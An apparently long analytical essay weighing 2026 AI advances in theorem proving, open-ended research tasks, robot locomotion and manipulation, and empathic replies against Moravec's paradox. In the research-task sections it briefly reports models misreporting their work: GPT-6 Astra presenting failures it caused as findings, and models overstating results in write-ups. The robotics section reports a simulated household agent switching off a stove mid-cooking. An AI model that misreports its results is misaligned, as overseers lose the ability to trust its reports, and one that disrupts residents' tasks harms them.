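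This history partly supports Narayanan's guess that "abstract" reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the abilities it depends on. Programs that used only logic never reached research mathematics, while networks trained on all kinds of writing did. But those networks had never controlled a body, so the abilities that reasoning depends on need not be the evolved sensory and motor abilities Moravec described.

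### What machines proved in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems where it said the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each result cost less than $2,000. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the proofs, which have computer-checkable versions, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

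A much larger release followed on October 6, and this time OpenAI included the number of problems it had given the model. There were about 4,000 open problems, and OpenAI published papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the model had fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and had solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

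The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems posed. That rate is extraordinary for research, though it would be a poor exam score, because researchers don't have to use the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

One of the October results was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the two limits are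 10^21 and 10^12.

The full proof came six weeks later, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right theorem, and several separately written programs checked the raw proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Experts still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they had done this beforehand. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

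The Riemann proof is weaker evidence than the October release of what machines can do alone, because Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. By his own account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he chose the two ideas to combine and the setting in which to combine them, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Anthropic can't be accused of picking an easy target, though. Mowshowitz points out that one could reasonably ask whether earlier results came from AI selectively solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

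The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) deals with the worry about selection more systematically in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives an older baseline, a half-life of about a hundred years for notable conjectures. At that rate, roughly one in 300 would be resolved in six months, compared with nearly one in three in djbinder's count. Neither the differences between the two lists nor people's better memory for some conjectures could account for a gap that size.

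These proofs arguably took some imagination. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and called both solutions "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues were less impressed by the originality of the 7/8 result, which made two existing methods compatible, though mathematicians often make progress that way too.

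Proving a theorem does not explain it, though. Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out, and he released only the code. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues for keeping human understanding central, partly because he expects people to find new uses for the October results once they understand the ideas. No program can certify that an explanation has made anything clearer, so even within mathematics some work is open-ended.

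### Where judging the result is hard

The clearest evidence on open-ended work comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own employees' jobs. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), all of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it.

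The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

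*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better human work.

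That last failing helps explain why 82% is not enough here when 6% was enough in mathematics. A proof checker rejects bad proofs with almost no effort. Finding the missing 18% of a research article takes about as much expertise as writing one, and a model that prefers its own draft can't do it reliably.

Epoch AI's test has a built-in bias against machines. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop each task once a model masters it, the result that "none met the standard on any task" will hold for the remaining tasks even as models improve.

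Inventing a training method for neural networks falls between closed and open-ended work. Anyone can score a new method by training a network with it, but each trial costs money and gives a noisy result, and nobody can list the methods worth trying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the human method. The company Prime Intellect got a similar result with agents that had no internet access. Some models chose and ran experiments far better than others, but the winning ingredients all resembled published methods.

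*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published the same month, points the other way. It tested research taste, meaning the choice of which experiment to run next. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, needing only about 43% as much computing for its experiments. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, they would have matched the best expert attempts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

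The two findings are compatible. In *TasteVal*, someone else had already decided what was worth investigating, and the model had to investigate it efficiently. Epoch AI's tests required models to come up with a new idea, and its staff tasks also required them to decide which findings mattered. The tests also used different models, which could explain some of the difference when abilities double every three months.

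Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published, and asked those researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. Researchers who have spent months on a question may well judge a rival answer harshly, though MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the coauthors at least recorded their own predictions before the runs.

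AI companies describe a larger role for their models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt, and that Anthropic attributes only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction to people. However, that percentage gives little indication of which decisions matter most, and Anthropic was describing incremental work between major changes of approach. Its account fits the finding that models are better at refining methods than inventing them.

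### How far Narayanan is right

Most of this evidence fits Narayanan's claim that AI cannot yet replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research. No model met Epoch AI's standard, and the authors in the July study rejected both papers. But he also suggests that the closed domains where AI has succeeded are narrow, whereas the 2026 proofs needed ideas from distant fields and good judgement about what to try. His other suggestion, that AI reasoning is limited by a lack of ways to check the answers, explains the results better. Even so, *TasteVal* shows that a model can beat experts at one important part of open-ended research.

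*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is certainly a gap, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker, because performance is improving on both kinds of task. In mathematics, machines went from a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months. On Epoch AI's tasks, the best average rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, if the two rounds are comparable. Nobody has a scale that measures both theorems and research articles, so nobody can measure whether the gap is growing.

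### Is reasoning now harder than movement?

Claim (c) already fails for reasoning if the standard is the median adult. The median adult can't prove an open conjecture and would probably do worse than Claude Fable 5.2 at the work Epoch AI pays trained people to do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still found important areas where it was well behind experts, but they are a higher standard than the median adult.

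A defender of the claim could raise the standard to that of a trained professional, which machines do not meet in open-ended reasoning. The same standard must then apply to robots, so claim (c) would require a robot that works in a stranger's home as well as a professional cleaner or cook. Robots do not yet fold clothes as well as an ordinary shop employee.

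## Physical skill: what robots can and cannot do

Physical skill consists of several abilities, and robots have advanced in them at very different speeds. By late 2026, the fastest humanoid robot could outrun any person on a flat track, yet earlier that year the makers of two of the best-known humanoids would not promise that their robots could climb any staircase. Robots handled towels far better than plugs and keys. They could recognize most household objects, but a change of light or tablecloth could cause mistakes, and many robots got stuck when something unexpected happened. A median adult handles everyday tasks like these without much thought, and robots are closest to that standard in locomotion.

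### Locomotion

Engineers used to program each movement of a walking robot with equations that simplified its physics, for example by treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score, has replaced most of this. Engineers train a typical walking controller roughly as follows:

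1. They build a simulated robot with the same weight, joints and motors as the real one, and run thousands of copies at once. With 4,000 copies, an hour of simulated time provides about five and a half months of practice.
2. Many times a second, a neural network takes in the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the speed the robot should be moving at. It outputs a target angle for each joint.
3. A simple formula converts each target into a turning force: stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed. The motor therefore behaves like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, with a shock absorber to stop it from overshooting.
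4. A scoring rule rewards the robot for moving at the right speed and penalizes falls, jerky movements and wasted energy.
5. At first the copies fall over almost immediately. The training program adjusts the network to make the movements that scored better more likely, and repeats this until the copies walk.
6. Engineers vary the friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors from copy to copy, and add random shoves. A network that can walk in all these versions has a better chance in the real world, which no simulation matches exactly.
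7. They load the finished network onto the real robot.

Researchers had tried reinforcement learning on robots long before it worked well. Sangbae Kim, an engineer at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that a robot with conventional motors broke whenever it made a mistake outside the simulation. He pioneered electric motors that yield under impact, and these have become much cheaper over the past decade. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas credits better hardware, better algorithms and training in simulation for the humanoids that now play in RoboCup, a robot soccer tournament. They fall less than they used to, and people no longer have to follow them around the field.

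The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, tested these controllers in public. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reported that the winner ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The best robot a year earlier took 21.50 seconds (Zhang, Tao and Sun, *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*, 2026). But several runners, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers. Only one team finished the 4×100-metre relay, which required the robots to pass a baton.

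Stairs are harder for robots than a flat track because they vary in height, depth and grip, and sometimes have objects left on them. Moravec expected general-purpose robots to manage stairs by 2010. In March 2026, Quanta Magazine asked whether two leading humanoids, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Agility Robotics' Digit, could handle any set of stairs or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility, and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics after many years, said, "I don't think it's totally solved."

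Doors are difficult because the robot has to walk and handle something at the same time. It must turn a handle of unknown stiffness, pull the door along the arc its hinges allow, and step out of the way without losing its balance. Some builders avoid part of the problem by using wheels. A wheeled robot can carry more and is less likely to fall. But it can't climb stairs or step over clutter, as Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

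### From a picture to a movement

Robots that handle many different objects increasingly use a vision-language-action model. Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put a cup in the sink. The model divides each camera image into small patches and converts every patch, and every word of the instruction, into a list of numbers. The layers of the network combine these lists, linking the word "cup" to the patches that show one. The model uses the result to compute a short series of commands for where the gripper should go, how it should turn, and whether it should open or close. The arm carries out the commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

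In *LA4VLA* (2026), for example, the robot has one camera on its wrist and another that views the scene from outside. It can make at most 800 small movements in each attempt to press a button. If the model produces 25 movements at a time, the robot gets about 32 rounds of looking and moving.

The robot learns mostly by imitating people who steer it by remote control. But even a small error can put the arm somewhere those people never put it. The next picture is then slightly unfamiliar, the next movement is slightly worse, and the errors can build up. If each round of picture and movement has a 1% chance of starting such a series of errors, and the robot never recovers from one, it will get through 32 rounds only about 72% of the time.

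### Why contact is the hard part

Such a model outputs positions for the arm to reach. Positions are enough while the arm moves through air, but once it touches something, the result also depends on how hard it pushes.

Kuindersma's example is a robot arm that writes on a whiteboard without smashing the tip of the marker. Engineers have known how to do this for more than 40 years. They program the arm to behave as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to its target, much like the joints of the walking robot. The arm pushes with a force roughly equal to the spring's stiffness multiplied by the distance to the target.

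Suppose the robot misjudges the position of the board and aims 5 millimetres behind its surface. With a spring stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the marker presses with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, which would ruin the tip. At 200 newtons per metre, it presses with only 1 newton. But if the spring were that soft in every direction, friction would drag the letters out of shape, so the engineer makes it soft toward the board and stiff along the surface.

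This method requires the engineer to know a lot about the robot, the board and the task, and nobody can provide that knowledge for every object in a house. A neural network could learn it, but most robot models learn positions from video or human demonstrations. Kuindersma says that many of the signals needed for intelligent force control are missing from these recordings. A video shows where a hand went, but not how hard it squeezed. A real egg and a solid steel one may look the same on video, though the real egg needs a much gentler grip.

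Robots can partly compensate by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do fairly precisely by going very slowly. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so an arm moving at a tenth of the speed hits with a hundredth of the energy. This is partly why Atlas moves gracefully when it touches only the floor but very slowly when it grasps car parts. A slow robot may still be useful at night in an empty kitchen, but it fails any standard that requires human speed, such as the one in the 2016 survey question about laundry.

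Better hands would help too. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

### More data or a different design

Roboticists disagree about how to give robots this skill. Russ Tedrake of MIT thinks the hardware is already good enough. He argues for collecting large amounts of data and training large models on it, as the developers of language models did. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that the architecture of vision-language-action models is "just all wrong". He wants to replace it with networks that can learn physical basics such as force and acceleration. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, has been surprised by how much robots can do with positional data alone, but doubts that even an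 internet-sized collection of it would be enough.

Part of the disagreement may depend on what the data contain. More recordings of positions won't supply the missing force data, but recordings from touch sensors could. A large model might then learn force control without a new architecture.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports Tedrake on hardware. It tested ten robot models on 18 real tabletop tasks, with ten attempts at each. The best model succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts, while expert operators steering the same kinds of arms remotely succeeded every time. Operators of such arms usually feel little of what the gripper touches, so pictures and positions can be enough if a human brain interprets them. But these operators had a lifetime of experience with bottles and plugs, and more than 1,500 hours with the robots, so their success doesn't show that Tedrake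 is right about the models.

The individual tasks show how much contact matters. One model stacked bowls in seven of ten attempts, but the ten models together failed all 100 attempts to plug in a charger. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, robots also almost always failed to plug in a charger, drive a screw or put a ring on a rod.

Robots are already getting better at some contact tasks, at least in simulation. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested a method for improving robot programs and raised their success at fastening screws from 9% to 82%. Success at inserting a key rose only from 0% to 18%, and at plugging in a charger from 11% to 23%. A real robot would probably do worse, because the simulator provided the programs with depth measurements and simulated contact is simpler than real contact.

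### How often robots succeed at housework

Newman warns that a video of a robot doing chores may show the one success in 100 attempts. Even in published tests, researchers typically run fewer than 15 trials, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). If a robot succeeds in 9 of 15 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 80%.

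Figure, a robot maker, ran the largest of the 2026 tests in real, unfamiliar homes. Its chief executive announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training (Adcock, 2026). The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task (Salvador, 2026). The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in what 爱范儿 (2026) describes as a blind evaluation. Robots with the same hardware but no earlier training on a large collection of human behaviour succeeded in only 9% of trials.

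That improvement supports Tedrake's side of the argument. But Figure chose the homes and the chores, and towels and bedding can be handled even with a clumsy grip. Its robots also left nearly half the beds unmade, too high a failure rate for a human cleaner to keep the job.

Researchers get widely varying results, even when they test the same model. One of the most frequently tested is π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. *RxBrain* (2026) compared it with a newer model on three household tasks: setting a table, folding and storing glasses, and picking up trash. *HEIR* (2026) tested it on 20 tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues included harder tasks, such as hanging mugs and taking Lego apart. In each case the researchers first trained π0.5 on data from their own robots or scenes.

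| Test | Tasks | Best model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RxBrain* | Three household tasks | 87% | 82% |
| *HEIR* | 20 pick-and-place tasks | 68% | 37% |
| Chen and colleagues | 18 varied tabletop tasks | 13% | 13% |

A headline based on any one of these figures could overstate what robots can do. The 82% figure shows that π0.5 can become fairly reliable at a few tasks it has practised, but it is little evidence of how well the model would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. *HEIR* found that, without further training, existing open models failed so badly in its household scenes that testing them was uninformative.

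Performance also drops when a robot's surroundings change. In *X2Real*, one model's success rate fell from 54% to 34% when the simulated conditions differed from those in training. *HomeLoop* (2026) had a language model run a household robot and smart-home devices in simulation. Its success rate fell from 60% in the main house to 42% on the same tasks in other homes. In seven of eight other homes, it also switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, says in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) that models can succeed almost every time in controlled settings, but that performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. He expects robots to complete about 80% of everyday tasks in unfamiliar places within two to ten years.

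The Beijing games included a housework contest in which the organizers, not the robot makers, set the tasks. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, describes the rules. Robots from 38 teams had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry in an apartment, for up to 300 points. When a parcel arrived during the run, the robot had to stop, bring it inside and resume its work. If a person intervened, the whole run counted as remote control and earned half the points.

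A robot from the Chinese company Galbot won without human help, in a run of more than 20 minutes. It scored 305, presumably including a bonus, according to 张 (2026), in *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用*, which reads like an advertisement for Galbot. According to the same report, however, most teams in the contests based on real jobs chose remote control, despite the penalty. The runners-up also worked without human help, after more than three months of preparation, according to 赵 (2026), in *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩*. The contest therefore showed that the best robots can string many chores together and return to them after an interruption, but not that they can do so in a home and with a list of chores that nobody has prepared them for.

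Robots can learn particular chores quickly, though. After the first games in 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson complained that people wanted robots to do chores, not sports. He proposed 15 challenges, such as turning a T-shirt the right way out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, and expected them to take years. Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected* reports that a robot from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within three months.

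Reliability is further off. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, but in a home others could break a glass, spill a hot pan or injure a toddler. In 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*.

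### Perception and recovery from surprises

Robots can now recognize many objects, but they also have to judge what to do with them. The robot in *Cleanly-DINO* (2026) wiped ketchup, mustard and barbecue sauce off a table. People who compared before-and-after photographs rated its work 3.64 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.39 for human wipers. When the table was covered with a dark floral tablecloth, the robot's vision system marked the entire table as dirty. A single example could correct this, but a household robot would constantly meet new patterns, and its owner would have to notice each mistake.

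Weather causes similar trouble outdoors. In the firefighting contest at the Beijing games, robots had to identify hazardous materials, close valves and put out a fire within 30 minutes. Sun (2026) reported in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* that rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision and handling, and that only three of the 12 teams that competed that day finished. One of the finishers had to aim its extinguisher twice. Its team had sensibly planned for a failed attempt by programming it to try up to three times and to stop if it saw white smoke.

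Unforeseen failures are harder to deal with. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026), four vision-language-action models steered simulated robots through kitchens in 7,500 runs. Half of the runs failed, and every failed run continued until time ran out. In one, the robot travelled 69 centimetres in the last part of the run and ended it 7 centimetres farther from its goal. Most people who noticed they were getting no closer to their goal would try another way. The models did especially badly when the goal was a door or a person, neither of which had been a target in the original version of the task.

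Robots recover better from falls than from other mishaps, because engineers can simulate falling as easily as walking. Guo Yijie, who led development of the robot that won the 100 metres, said that getting up quickly is part of the robots' training (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). But engineers can't simulate everything that might go wrong while a robot makes dinner, because nobody can list it all.

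### Driving, racing and table tennis

Machines match or beat people at some physical tasks, most importantly driving. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure depends on few cases, and Waymo has an interest in the result. The cars also drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped, and remote staff can advise them in unclear situations. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss, and the trips were on ordinary streets with cyclists, roadworks and other drivers.

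An autonomous racing drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2023. It used only its own camera and motion sensors, and its controller had learned to race by trial and error in simulation. The human pilots had a clear advantage after a crash, because they could often fly on if the drone still worked, while Swift had not been trained to do so.

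In a 2024 study, D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a robot arm play table tennis against 29 people. It won 13 of the matches, including all those against beginners and 55% of those against intermediate players, but lost every match against advanced players. This is a good amateur standard, and the robot would probably have beaten most adults.

Running robots have an even greater advantage over humans at longer distances than in the sprint. Live Science (2026) lists a robot's time of 2 minutes 21.6 seconds for 1,500 metres, against a human world record of 3 minutes 26 seconds. A year earlier, the best robot had taken more than six and a half minutes. At the 2026 games, the fastest robots ran the 1,500 metres at 10.6 metres per second, slightly faster than they ran the 400 metres. Human record pace drops from 9.3 metres per second over 400 metres to 7.3 over 1,500, because muscles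 tire in a way that motors do not.

These tasks all involve either very little contact or the same contact again and again. A car should touch only the road, and a racing drone should touch nothing. A runner's feet meet the same track thousands of times, and a table tennis robot always hits the same kind of ball with the same bat. A simulator can reproduce such contact well enough for training. Success is also simple to score, and the task doesn't change partway through.

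The results in sports therefore show mastery of narrow tasks, not of movement in general. Driving is a much broader task, and Waymo's cars are an exception to Moravec's observation because they combine perception and movement in places that change from minute to minute. But they control only a steering wheel, an accelerator and brakes, and never have to pick anything up. The water on Moravec's 1998 landscape has risen a long way up the peak for locomotion, but has barely reached the parts of hand-eye coordination that involve plugs and keys. The developers of the fastest runner have not turned its success into general physical skill. A robot from the Tiangong team, which belongs to the same Beijing centre, completed only one of the three tasks at the firefighting contest.

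## Empathic replies: how machines compare with people

Machines have done better at writing to people in distress than at any other part of social interaction. In most published comparisons, readers rated a language model's reply as more empathic than a person's, even when the person was a doctor or a trained crisis responder. Anyone who thinks Moravec's order has failed will probably cite these studies first, so it matters what they measured.

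### What a rating measures

Psychologists use "empathy" for several things. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Some psychologists add motivational empathy, the wish to make the other person better off. Expressed empathy is only what shows in words or behaviour, as in a comforting letter. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science.

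The differences between human and machine replies matter when someone is bereaved. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) asked people to imagine going to their father's house to tell him at last how much they cared, and finding an ambulance there. He had died in his sleep. Someone might reply, "I'm so sorry. You went there to tell him what he meant to you, and it must hurt terribly that you never got the chance."

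A friend who wrote this reply might have understood that the unsaid words hurt most, and might have cried while writing. A funeral director might understand the situation just as well but feel nothing, because it is the fifth such letter that week. Someone else might copy the lines from a book of condolences without thinking about the father. The words are the same in all three cases, so a reader has no reason to score them differently. The dead man's brother might be too upset to write more than "Call me", and his reply would probably get the lowest score.

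A rating study therefore measures expressed empathy, even when it asks about the other kinds. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, 2026) measured cognitive empathy by asking whether "the author seems to detect the emotional state" of the person seeking advice. A high score means that the text reads as if its author understood how that person felt. Other tests are needed to find out whether language models actually work out what people feel, and most researchers in this field assume that the models feel nothing.

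### The size of the advantage

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. Each study compared chatbot answers to real patients' questions or complaints with answers from doctors, nurses or other health workers. At least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of the studies, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two.

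Thirteen studies, including one of those in which dermatologists did better than AI, reported figures that the reviewers could pool. The pooled effect size was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). An effect size of this kind is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary.

If AI and human scores follow bell curves of the same width, an effect size of d = 0.87 means that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The general formula for this probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because the gap between two random scores varies √2 times as much as one score does. For d = 0.87, d/√2 is about 0.62, and Φ(0.62) is about 0.73.

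The individual studies varied enormously:

| Human writers | Effect size | Pairs the AI would win |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | −0.99 | 24% |
| Neurologists | 0.15 | 54% |
| Doctors, nurses and clinic staff in internal medicine | 0.48 | 63% |
| All 13 pooled studies | 0.87 | 73% |
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | 2.08 | 93% |

Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the result in any particular clinic. The nine studies of GPT-4, the newer of the two main models, have an average effect size of 1.03. They differ so much that a tenth study could plausibly find anything from no advantage to an effect size of about 2.1.

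The quality of the evidence is also mediocre. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Seven studies used hand-picked questions. In two studies, a human expert checked the chatbot's answers and blocked unsafe ones, so the scores partly reflect the expert's work. Fourteen of the 15 studies assessed empathy with their own unvalidated measures, usually a single question. Only the study of neurologists used a validated questionnaire, and it found the smallest advantage for AI in the pool. The questionnaire may not explain that result, because the study also used only four patient emails.

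Outside health care, AI's advantage is smaller but more consistent. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans, and a companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, gives the statistics. All 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with an average of 0.54, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). By the same formula, the AI would win about 65% of pairs. The advantage may be smaller than in health care because many of these human writers only had to be supportive, whereas a doctor also has a medical question to answer.

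### Was the comparison fair?

Many of the human writers had little reason to try hard. In the best-known study, from 2023, the doctors were volunteers answering strangers on Reddit. Clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. For *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), health workers recruited online replied to nine difficult situations in 8 to 15 minutes, less than two minutes for each. Thirty raters gave these replies an average of 2.6 out of 5, and gave both ChatGPT's and Claude's 4.1.

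Professionals answered their own patients, with the medical records at hand, in only two of the 15 health studies. In one, the dermatologists scored higher than the AI. In the other, the AI's advantage was 0.48, which is below average. These results suggest that knowing the patient helps, but two studies are too few to settle the matter.

Other researchers recruited better human writers and still found an AI advantage, though a smaller one. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers preferred AI replies even to those of crisis responders. Wenger and colleagues had student research assistants write the human replies in their first experiment, and the AI led by almost 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. When they used replies from crisis responders and from ordinary writers whom judges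 had selected as highly empathic, the lead fell to about 0.2 points. Hurried or unskilled writers therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the machines' advantage.

Chatbots can score higher than people on empathy even when they write less. Gueorguieva and colleagues paid people with a background in psychology to answer 101 posts from Reddit users seeking support. Their replies averaged 234 words. Two of the three language models wrote much less, averaging 147 and 166 words, and still scored higher. The effect sizes for the three models ranged from 0.37 to 0.45. A study of plastic surgery patients provides a weaker test of whether length matters. ChatGPT's full-length answers scored higher on empathy than the professionals' answers, while its brief answers did not differ significantly from them, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

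Style is harder to separate from the result, because it is a large part of the skill of writing a reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the phrases in each reply into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling or giving advice, and looked for recurring sequences. The models usually restated what the person had said, assured them that the feeling made sense, sometimes added sympathy or encouragement, and then gave advice and information. Between 88% and 92% of the models' replies contained this sequence, compared with 61% of the human ones. The models never mentioned a similar experience of their own, while 17% of the paid writers did, as did 68% of the Reddit users in a second sample.

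The formula works well on raters who see a handful of replies and can't know that thousands of other people got nearly the same ones. Someone who turned to the same chatbot after every bad day would have more chance to notice the formula, but a study of single replies can't show whether it would then lose its appeal.

The raters were also not usually the people in distress. All the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review were onlookers, and a patient may want something from a reply that a medical student rating it does not. But AI replies also score higher when the recipients judge them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people in 2024 to describe a difficult situation of their own, and those who got an AI reply felt more heard than those who got a human one. In Wenger and colleagues' fourth experiment, which also used events from the participants' own lives, the AI replies scored about a quarter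 of a point higher, both for empathy and for making people feel heard.

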